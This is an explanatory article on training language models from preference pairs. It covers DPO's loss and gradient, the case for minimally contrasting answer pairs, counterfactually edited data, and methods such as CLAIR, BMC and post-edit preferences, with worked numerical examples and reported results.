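# Learning preferences from an answer and its minimal revision: contrastive revisions (CLAIR), anchored objectives (APO) and related methods

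## How models are trained on pairs of answers

Contrastive revision is a way of making training data for large language models. A person or a second model lightly edits the first model's answer to improve it, and the first model then trains on both versions, with the edited one labeled as better. The best-known procedure of this kind is Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, along with a family of training objectives meant to suit the relation between such data and the model. Both modify ordinary preference learning, in which a judge picks the better of two separately written answers.

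### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many smaller probabilities. In the notation that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) use in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, x is the prompt, y the answer and π the model. If the answer consists of the tokens t₁ to t_n, then

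π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(t_n | x, t₁, …, t_n₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are very small. For example, 200 tokens at 0.5 each give about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore use the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The three-token answer has a log-probability of −2.4, and the 200-token answer has a log-probability of −139. When the log-probability rises by 1, the answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

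Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) uses the term "post-training" for the methods that developers apply afterwards. The first of these is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers a higher probability. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss as pre-training. A loss is a number that training tries to make smaller, in this case the negative log-probability of the right tokens. The main difference is that developers leave the prompt out of the SFT loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

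Each SFT example is one answer to copy. The data contain no bad answers, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid, and no signal about which features made the good answer good. Writing excellent answers is also slow and expensive for people. Comparing two finished answers is often easier, which is the practical reason for using preference data.

### How judges produce preference pairs

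Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers take the model after SFT, give it a prompt and sample two answers, which differ because sampling is random. A human annotator reads both and marks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt x, the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used public collection, contains 170,000 conversations that each end in two alternative answers and a label.

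Variants of the recipe differ in who writes the answers and who judges them. Answers are on-policy if the model in training (the target model) wrote them, and off-policy if another model or a person did. The judge can be a person or a language model. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training now come from AI judges, with a strong model rating other models' outputs to decide the winner and loser in each pair.

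Rafailov and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are by having human volunteers and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judge pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. When the two summaries came from systems of similar quality, two people agreed with each other only 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions. When one system was clearly worse, agreement rose to about 86%, both between people and between GPT-4 and people. At least on this task, an AI judge was about as reliable as a second person, but neither was very reliable when the summaries were close in quality.

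In the same experiment, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When told simply to choose the better summary, it preferred those from the paper's own method 47% of the time. This rose to 54% when the instruction also asked for conciseness, while human judges preferred them 58% of the time. Adding this one criterion changed which system came out ahead. The finished dataset records only which answer won, so a reader cannot tell whether it won on substance or on length.

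### From comparisons to a reward

To train on such labels, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which links the scores of two answers to the chance that one beats the other. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that y_w beats y_l to σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The target model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the target model towards higher scores. A penalty with strength β keeps the target model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of it made before this stage. Without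 the penalty, the target model can drift into odd text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

This pipeline requires several networks and a good deal of tuning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. Its starting point is a known result about the penalised problem just described. For any reward r, the best possible target model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that all probabilities add up to 1. One can solve this equation for r:

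r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same number for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference of their scores. Z(x) cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, which measures how far training has moved an answer's probability away from where it started:

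r_w = β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)], and likewise r_l for the losing answer

The DPO loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

In DPO, the target model also serves as the reward model, and training needs only the fixed set of pairs. In the summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in later comparisons, but notes that developers of leading models still widely use DPO and related methods because they are simple to run.

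### One step with numbers

In this example, β = 0.1, as in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, and the reference model gives the winning answer a log-probability of −120 and the losing answer −100. Before training, the target model is identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, both implicit rewards are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The losing answer is far more probable than the winning one, but this doesn't affect the loss, because the rewards depend only on how much each answer's log-probability has changed since training began.

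The gradient, the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters, has a simple form in DPO. It combines a push to raise log π(y_w | x) with an equal push to lower log π(y_l | x), and multiplies both by β × σ(r_l − r_w). At the start this factor is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Suppose that the update brings the winning answer to −118 and the losing answer to −103. (A single real update moves them much less; large numbers keep the arithmetic readable.) Then:

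- r_w = 0.1 × (−118 + 120) = 0.2
- r_l = 0.1 × (−103 + 100) = −0.3
- r_w − r_l = 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622
- the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474

The factor in front of the next update is now 0.1 × σ(−0.5) = 0.038. It keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so pairs the model ranks wrongly count for more than pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting was necessary, because the model could degenerate when trained with a naive version that left it out.

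### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the difference r_w − r_l, which stays the same if both rewards rise or fall by the same amount. The loss therefore does not require the desired outcome shown in the numbers above, where the reward rises for the winning answer and falls for the losing one. The table shows three different updates from the same starting point.

| Movement | Winning answer, from −120 | Losing answer, from −100 | r_w | r_l | r_w − r_l | Loss |
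|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner up, loser down | −118 | −103 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both up | −112 | −97 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both down | −123 | −108 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

These results are equally good by the measure that training uses, but the models are quite different. In the second row, the losing answer has become about 20 times as likely as before. In the third row, the winning answer has become about 20 times less likely. Since all probabilities must add up to 1, the probability that these two answers lost has gone to other answers, which no judge has compared. The only combination that cannot improve the loss from its starting value is a fall in the winning answer's probability together with a rise in the losing answer's.

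Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO gradient as increasing the likelihood of the winning answer and decreasing that of the losing answer. The gradient does push in these directions, but the likelihoods may not follow, because both answers depend on the same parameters and a push on one also moves the other. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted training runs on Reddit summaries. Both log-probabilities rose overall in one run and fell in another, while the gap between them widened in each run, as intended. Lambert reports that both often fall, with the losing answer's falling further. Yuan and colleagues attribute such joint movements partly to the wording that the two answers share.

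Whether this is harmful depends on the answers. Yuan and colleagues give two harmful cases. If the losing answer is unsafe, developers want it to become less likely, and a wider gap does not ensure that. If the winning answer is a correct solution from a human expert or a stronger model, developers want it to become more likely, or at least no less likely. In other cases the desired change is unclear, such as when both answers come from a half-trained model and neither is much good. A preference label only ranks the two answers against each other, so the preferred one may still be poor.

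*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) notes that most methods for learning from pairs, like DPO, minimise some function of the difference between two scores. The reward model in classic RLHF is trained this way too. Shifting its scores is mostly harmless, because adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change their ranking, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best target model either. In DPO, though, the scores are built from the target model's own probabilities, so when both scores for a pair fall, the model has become less likely to write either answer.

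### An example pair

A preference label doesn't determine how the probabilities move, and it also doesn't record why one answer was preferred. Suppose a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year, and a model produces two answers. The first is "Yes. 2100 is divisible by 4, so it is a leap year." The second opens with "Great question!" and states that 2100 will not be a leap year. It then gives the rule in three bullet points (years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100, unless they are also divisible by 400), adds that 2000 did have a 29 February, and wishes the user fun with the calendar. The judge picks the second answer, which is the right choice because the first is wrong.

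The second answer is correct, but it is also several times as long, friendlier, formatted as a list, and illustrated with an example. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and DPO multiplies the whole sum by a single factor, so training pushes up "Great question!" and the bullet marks as much as the word "not". A model that learned only the greeting and the list would also lower its loss on this pair, and could still get the next century year wrong. The judge may have checked the leap-year rule or may have liked the tone, and the dataset records the same label in both cases. Lambert regards style as a large part of what preference training is for, and his examples contrast a blunt reply with a warm one and a plain reply with a heavily formatted one.

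## The argument for pairs that differ in few respects

An editor can correct the wrong leap-year answer by changing a few words. "Yes. 2100 is divisible by 4, so it is a leap year" becomes "No. 2100 is a century year not divisible by 400, so it is not a leap year." Both versions have the same tone and form, and the new one is only a few words longer. A judge who prefers the new version almost certainly does so because it is right. Such a pair has minimal contrast, meaning its answers differ in few respects, ideally only in those that make one better.

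The idea has a precedent in linguistics, as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in meaning and in a single sound, like "pat" and "bat". Since nothing else differs, the change from p to b must account for the change in meaning.

Minimal contrast and the quality gap, which is how much better the winning answer is, are separate properties of a pair. A tiny edit can create a large quality gap, for example when "safe" becomes "unsafe" in a reply about mixing two cleaning products. Two condolence letters by different writers may have no sentences in common and still be equally good. Papers use the word "contrastive" for both properties, which are easy to confuse because an answer edited by a strong model is often both close to the original and much better than it.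 Researchers disagree about whether the closeness or the improvement helps training.

### The premises

The argument for minimal contrast begins with the preference label, which applies to two whole answers and therefore to every difference between them. Many of these differences have nothing to do with the judge's choice, but the model learns from any difference that lowers the loss, so a pair with fewer irrelevant differences gives the model fewer wrong things to learn.

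How many of the differences between two answers are irrelevant depends on who wrote them. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that the two answers in a pair are usually written without reference to each other. They argue that the differences are then often stylistic or otherwise superficial. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which a pair is two replies to the same Reddit post. One commenter may tell an anecdote while another lists five steps. Training then has to divide the credit for one win among many features, which machine-learning researchers call a credit assignment problem. In a blog post, *Addressing Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, D'Oosterlinck warns that the model may pick up on irrelevant features.

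*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows in an artificial test that this can happen. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, information about two hotels and had it choose one for the user, as described in their summary *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. They built the training data so that relevant features, such as ratings, were correlated with irrelevant ones, such as street numbers. After ordinary DPO, the model performed poorly on test data in which this correlation was absent or reversed. Because the researchers planted the correlation themselves, the test gives no estimate of how often DPO learns from such features in real data.

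### An example with three attributes

A linear reward makes the argument exact. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its correctness, length and warmth, with weights a, b and c that training has to find. Which of two answers gets the higher reward then depends only on how they differ in these attributes. The difference in each attribute is +1 if the winner has more of it, −1 if the winner has less, and 0 if the answers are equal. The reward agrees with the label only if the weighted sum of these differences is positive.

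| Winner compared with loser | Requirement on the weights |
|---|---|
| More correct, longer and warmer | a + b + c > 0 |
| More correct, otherwise equal | a > 0 |
| Warmer, otherwise equal | c > 0 |
| More correct but less warm, same length | a − c > 0 |

The pair that differs in all three attributes is compatible with a = −1, b = 1 and c = 1, a reward that favours wrong answers as long as they are long and warm. If every direction of the weight vector is equally likely beforehand, about 30% of the directions with a + b + c > 0 have a negative weight for correctness. A pair that differs only in correctness excludes all of them. (Real labels are noisy, so a single pair shifts the odds and excludes nothing for certain.)

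A training step has a similar effect. If all weights start at 0, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss and the step size is 1, one update on the pair with three differences raises each weight by 0.5. A long, warm, wrong answer then scores −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 higher than a short, cool, correct one, which gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. If the update instead uses the pair that differs only in correctness, only the correctness weight rises to 0.5, and the wrong answer's chance is 38%.

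A pair with a single difference determines only the sign of a weight, though. Knowing that a > 0 and c > 0 doesn't tell us whether a correct but cool answer should beat a warm but wrong one. Developers who care about that trade-off need pairs that deliberately differ in both respects, with correctness and warmth in conflict, as in the last row of the table. The argument for minimal contrast is therefore an argument against unintended differences, and a developer may have good reasons to include more than one intended difference.

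### Shared words in the DPO loss

In DPO there are no named attributes, only tokens, but shared text drops out in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues write the implicit reward as a sum with one term for each token:

r(x, y) = β Σᵢ log [π(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) / π_ref(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)]

Take the losing answer "The year 2100 will be a leap year" and the winning answer "The year 2100 will not be a leap year", and treat each word as one token. The words "The year 2100 will" follow the same context in both answers. The model therefore gives them the same probabilities in both, and their terms disappear from the difference r_w − r_l. The cancellation is exact and holds throughout training, so these four words contribute nothing to the gradient. What remains is

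r_w − r_l = s(not | … will) + s(be a leap year | … will not) − s(be a leap year | … will)

where s is the sum of the terms for the words before the bar, given the text after it.

The words "be a leap year" occur in both answers but after different text, so their terms need not be equal. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce structured records, gives the general rule that gradient terms cancel up to the first token at which the answers differ, but identical tokens after that point can still contribute. They contribute less the more similarly an update affects their log-probabilities in the two contexts. If an update raises the log-probability of "leap" by 0.30 after "will not be a" and by 0.28 after "will be a", only the difference of 0.02, multiplied by β, enters the loss. The difference is likely to be larger for "be", because in the losing answer "be" competes with "not"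 as the next word after "will".

In the separately written pair, the answers differ from the first word on ("Yes" against "Great question!"), so nothing cancels exactly. An edited pair can also lose exact cancellation. If an editor replaces "Yes" with "No" at the start, every later word follows a different context, even if the text is otherwise identical. The number of edited words is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the training signal comes from the edits. In the structured records that *TAB-PO* deals with, part of the update can go to punctuation and field names after the first difference, although they don't determine whether the record is correct.

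A drawback of exact cancellation is that DPO cannot directly raise the probability of a correct shared word when it is too low. That probability can still change as a side effect of updates to other words. Yuan and colleagues show that the log-probabilities of two answers that differ only in their last token are more likely to rise or fall together when the shared opening is longer.

*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in dialogue for autism intervention, tested removing the shared words from the loss by giving them a weight of zero in both answers. Compared with the paper's main method, the score on a sycophancy benchmark fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and the outputs became longer and more repetitive. In ordinary DPO, zeroing the words before the first edit would change nothing, so any harm would have to come from zeroing the shared words after it. However, the main method in *TD-DPO* has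 its own token weights, so the result applies to ordinary DPO only indirectly.

### Random and systematic differences

With enough pairs, many irrelevant differences cancel out without any editing. Suppose the judge's choices don't depend on warmth, and warmth is unrelated to anything they do depend on. The warmer answer then wins about half the time, and the updates to the weight the model gives warmth average out to nearly zero. The average left by chance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, to about 0.1 of a single update after 100 pairs and 0.01 after 10,000. Minimal contrast therefore reduces the number of pairs needed when the irrelevant differences are random, but it hardly changes what the model eventually learns.

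Systematic differences don't cancel out. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among winners in preference datasets, and that RLHF strongly amplifies even a slight skew toward length. Human annotators also tend to reward answers that match the user's beliefs. In the linear example, if the winner is longer in 60 of every 100 pairs, the average length difference stays at 0.2 no matter how many pairs developers collect.

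*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, as with length. Or the feature may predict the preference because it is correlated with a relevant one, as a street number did in the hotel test. Both depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so more pairs from the same source don't help. The analysis assumes that an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt, which is at best approximately true of real language models.

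Developers could instead correct for a known bias, for example by penalising length. But irrelevant features are often correlated, and according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. A length penalty can also remove useful content. A light edit keeps many attributes constant at once, including some nobody has thought to measure. This is the strongest reason for using edited pairs, although it assumes that the reviser doesn't systematically introduce other changes, such as adding detail to every answer.

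Even perfect edits don't remove a bias the model already has. If the answers in every pair have the same length, training doesn't change the weight for length, and a model that rambled before training will go on rambling. Moya and colleagues address this with ties. They take a good answer, change only its irrelevant features, and label each version the winner half the time. In the linear example above, the update on three differences left warmth with a weight of 0.5. One step on a tie that differs in warmth, averaged over both possible winners, lowers this to about 0.38. The average update is zero once the model scores the two versions equally.

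### Edited reviews and contrast sets

Training on lightly edited text predates CLAIR. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk to edit film reviews. The workers were told to make each review fit the opposite label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8, and left the rest of the passage unchanged. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it.

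The researchers then trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with and without the revisions. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each word, and of BERT, a pretrained language model from Google.

| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on revisions | BERT on originals | BERT on revisions |
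|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

An SVM trained on the originals alone did no better than guessing on the revised reviews. It had learned, among other things, to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with complaint. Editors left such words alone because they have no bearing on the verdict. When the originals and revisions are combined, these words appear with both labels and lose their predictive value. An SVM trained on the combined data scored one or two points lower on ordinary reviews than one trained on an equal number of originals.

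BERT had much less to gain on film reviews, perhaps because its pretraining had already included text in which such patterns fail. But it improved on text from other sources. Trained with the revisions, it scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, against 80.0% when trained on the same number of original reviews, and it improved by about four points on both Twitter and Yelp data. These gains are better evidence than the scores on revised reviews, because revised reviews resemble half of the training data.

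Kaushik and others later proposed a causal explanation in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020). If editors change the passages that determine the label, adding noise to those passages should make a classifier perform worse on unfamiliar text, while adding noise elsewhere should help. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, report that noise in the edited passages hurt performance more than noise in other passages.

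Gardner and colleagues used small edits for testing instead of training. For ten existing datasets, researchers who knew the task well made small edits to test examples that usually changed the correct answer. They called the group of edited versions of an example a contrast set. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, a strong model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited examples. On film reviews, BERT's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. To check whether the edited examples were harder, the researchers answered some themselves. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, but their score fell by 6.8 points on another dataset.

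The contrast sets also exposed an error that ordinary tests would probably have missed. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A grammar parser that scored above 95% on a standard test got every version right in only 17.3% of contrast sets. It effectively chose based on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. This supports the premise that models rely on convenient patterns in ordinary data, but it doesn't settle whether training on edited examples would fix the problem.

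### Features that nobody edits

Later training experiments were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, studied natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues' data and compared it with the same model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The model trained on the edited data did no better on text from other sources. It did beat a model trained on only the 1,700 original examples from which the editors had started, so the edits helped, but fresh examples helped as much. A drawback of minimal contrast is that near-copies add less variety per example. The edited set contained only about 70% as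 many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

Joshi and He's explanation is that the process that makes "horror" uninformative in film reviews has the same effect on any relevant word that editors leave alone. Suppose "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true of a scene, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels. A classifier will learn from this pair that the verb matters and the number doesn't, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have made the sentence false. In their linear model, edits that cover only some of the relevant features can leave a classifier worse off than no edits at all. With the features scaled to a common size, this happens when the edited features account for less than about 77% of the squared strength of the relevant signal.

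They tested this by training RoBERTa on 1,400 examples with one type of edit at a time. After training on insertions, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary data. But training on insertions gave worse results than ordinary data on examples where the editor had replaced single words (67.8% against 75.2%) and on examples with negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Accuracy on unfamiliar text rose when they mixed more types of edit at the same total size. Edited data helped mainly when the training set had fewer than 2,000 examples, and ordinary data overtook it as the training set grew.

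Edits can also create new shortcuts. Crowd workers often made a sentence false by inserting "not" or "no", so contradiction became even more common among sentences with a negation word. When test sentences had an added negation that didn't change the correct label, models trained on edited data were 49.6% accurate, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had found a similar weakness.

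The same problem should be milder in preference training. A classifier is trained on the two versions as separate examples with opposite labels, so it can learn to ignore the features they share. DPO uses the difference between the versions, so a linear model learns nothing about an unedited feature but keeps the weight it already had. The model can still learn a new shortcut if the reviser improves every answer in the same way, because that pattern is easy to learn.

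### Qualities that a small edit cannot change

Small edits cannot fix some answers. An essay may present its points in the wrong order, a proof may start from an approach that cannot work, and a reply may answer at length when it should have asked what the user meant. If all pairs come from small edits, which can correct a date in an essay but cannot reorganise it, training will favour improvements in facts and wording over improvements in structure.

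The smallest edit also becomes harder to identify as a text grows. Kaushik and colleagues compared where two workers changed the same film review to reverse its verdict. Of all the places that either worker edited, both had changed 41.6% in reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% in reviews of more than 300 tokens. A long answer can therefore be revised in many ways, and what a model learns from a single revision depends on which one the editor chose.

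In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) relaxed the requirement for small edits. They generated variants of film reviews with larger changes and more varied language, but kept some similarity to the originals. In some settings, classifiers trained with these variants outperformed those trained with careful human edits. The result concerns only sentiment, where a larger rewrite can still have a clear label. Developers who want to improve the structure of long answers may have to accept pairs that differ in almost every sentence, or have judges compare outlines, where a change of plan is a small edit.

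## Making the better answer by revising the worse one

Kaushik and colleagues hired people to edit film reviews. CLAIR uses a language model to do the editing, so developers can obtain tens of thousands of revisions without hiring anyone. Revision also reverses the usual order of work, in which the answers are written first and then compared. A reviser knows from the start that the second answer should be better, and then has to write it.

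### The CLAIR procedure

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define CLAIR with two equations, in which M is the target model:

y_l = M(x)

y_w = Reviser(x, y_l)

In their experiments, the target model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and the reviser is GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model from OpenAI. They drew 32,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that covers many subjects. Each prompt then goes through four steps:

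1. The target model writes one answer. This is the losing answer.
2. GPT-4-turbo receives the prompt and the answer, with the instruction to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work. It first writes down its reasoning about what to improve and then writes out the corrected answer in full.
3. Software discards the revision if GPT-4-turbo ignored the required format or changed the length of the answer too much.
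4. If the revision passes, it becomes the winning answer.

The new answer should be clearer, more correct and more engaging. GPT-4-turbo must copy every part that it doesn't correct, and it must not indicate that the text is a correction. Without this last rule, winning answers could contain phrases like "in this improved version", and the target model would learn to write them. GPT-4-turbo writes its reasoning and the corrected answer under separate labels, so that only the answer goes into the pair.

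About 29,000 pairs remained after filtering out revisions that greatly changed an answer's length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say these changes mostly came from GPT-4-turbo misunderstanding the instruction. The paper doesn't give the cut-off, but any limit would also exclude some good revisions, such as one that cuts a rambling reply to the single sentence it should have been.

Neither filter tests whether the revision is better than the original answer. The revision is labeled as better simply because it is the revision, so the label is reliable only if the stronger model nearly always improves the answer. That is plausible when GPT-4-turbo revises the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model, but less so when the reviser is barely stronger than the target model. Developers could have a judge check each pair afterwards, but this requires a second model call.

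The losing answers are on-policy, so they contain mistakes that the target model makes. GPT-4-turbo revises them into the winning answers, which combine its corrections with the target model's text.

### An example: restaurants in Paris

One pair from the paper starts with a table of five restaurants, three in Paris, one in New York and one in London. The user asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to this table. Llama-3-8B-Instruct contradicted itself, counting two Paris restaurants under the criterion "Specificity" but counting and naming three under "Frequency". It concluded that the example was highly relevant and ended by asking for the user's own rating.

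GPT-4-turbo kept the same two criteria, in the same order, and the same verdict. It corrected the first count from two to three and listed the restaurants there as well. Under "Frequency" it added that three out of five is 60%, a majority. It also removed the closing question and added a passage about Paris's reputation as a culinary capital.

Replacing "only 2" with "3" would have fixed the factual error. The other changes are GPT-4-turbo's attempts to make the answer clearer or more engaging, and the remark about culinary capitals has no basis in the table. The two answers differ much less than two separately written ones would, but a model can still learn several things from the pair besides counting.

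The edits also mean that fewer of the shared words cancel exactly in DPO. Both answers open with the same clause, but then Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote "we can use the following criteria" and GPT-4-turbo wrote "let's consider the following criteria". This rewording improves nothing, and it comes before the corrected number, so exact cancellation ends before the first useful edit.

### Showing the reviser a good answer

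GPT-4-turbo had to find the counting error without help. On a hard mathematics problem, a reviser may change a correct step or miss the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the reviser a good answer to consult. Their method, BMC (Bridging and Modeling Correlations), makes the pairs in a bridging phase, then trains on them in a modeling phase with a loss that gives extra weight to the edited words.

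The bridging phase starts from an existing preference pair. A version of GPT-4-turbo receives the prompt and both answers, then changes the losing answer as little as possible to bring it in line with the winning one. Training uses the revised answer as the winner and the original losing answer as the loser. The original winning answer only guides the revision and is not used in training.

For question answering and mathematics, the guide is the correct answer from the training set, and the losing answer comes from the target model after supervised fine-tuning. Since that model has already trained on the correct answers, many of its answers need no repair. The reviser may reply "None" in these cases, which made up 31% of the question-answering data and 43% of the mathematics data, and Jiang and colleagues removed them. CLAIR's instruction has no such option, so GPT-4-turbo has to improve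 an answer even when nothing is wrong with it. For general instructions, Jiang and colleagues took both answers, written by various other models, from UltraFeedback and told the reviser which one people preferred.

They also compared four ways of making an edited pair. The reviser either improved the losing answer or made the winning answer worse, with or without the other answer as a guide. The table gives average accuracy in percent for question answering and mathematics. The last column gives the AlpacaEval 2 score, which is a model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo on 805 prompts, as decided by an automatic judge.

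| Training pairs | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser improved, with guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Loser improved, no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Winner made worse, with guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Winner made worse, no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |
| Original pairs, unedited | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |

The first row is the full BMC method, so the last row shows the original pairs trained with BMC's weighted loss instead of ordinary DPO. The guide helped in both directions, most clearly on AlpacaEval 2 when the reviser improved the loser. Making the winner worse helped on question answering but brought little or no gain over unedited pairs on mathematics and AlpacaEval 2. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, so chance could explain the gap between 18.9 and 17.6, but it less easily explains the gap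 between 22.4 and 17.6.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at writing bad answers because they are trained to write good ones. They measured similarity in meaning with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for comparison. The improved losing answers scored 0.88 against the real winners, while the artificially worsened answers scored 0.73 against the real losers. Worsening answers may also work less well because an invented mistake may be one that the target model would never make, and training against such a mistake has little effect on what the model writes.

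Another way to make similar pairs is to have the fine-tuned model continue the opening of a winning answer and use the result as the loser. The two answers then begin with identical text, but nothing ensures that the rest differs in a useful way. With ordinary DPO, these pairs gave slightly worse results than the original ones in all three areas (15.2 against 16.0 on AlpacaEval 2, for example). Shared wording therefore helps little unless the remaining difference is an improvement.

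With the guide, a weaker reviser may also be good enough. BMC scored 64.6, 49.4 and 21.8 in the three columns with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, almost as high as with GPT-4-turbo. We can't infer from this how well the same model would do in CLAIR, where it would have to find the errors by itself.

### Human edits

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta had annotators improve the answer they had just preferred. The edited answer ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one. Meta discarded pairs whose answers were similar. If this rule also covered edited answers, it would have removed the lightest edits, which come closest to minimal contrast. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta's process aimed at larger quality gaps.

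Translators have produced edited pairs for much longer. Before a company publishes a machine translation, a professional often corrects it, which is known as post-editing. The company then usually discards the raw translation, and if it trains a new system on the data, it uses the corrected text as an example to copy. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out that this wastes information, because the raw translation records what the editor found wrong, so they use it as the losing answer. They also expect the labels to be more reliable than a judge's, because two plausible translations can differ in fluency, faithfulness and formality at once. Earlier research also found that people agree less when they rank two translations than when they rate each on a five-point scale.

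Berger and colleagues tested this on Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, with 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian examples. Instead of DPO, they used a related objective, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises beyond it. They chose IPO because a post-edit is always preferred to the translation it came from, so no contrary labels limit the gap. The same is true of CLAIR's pairs.

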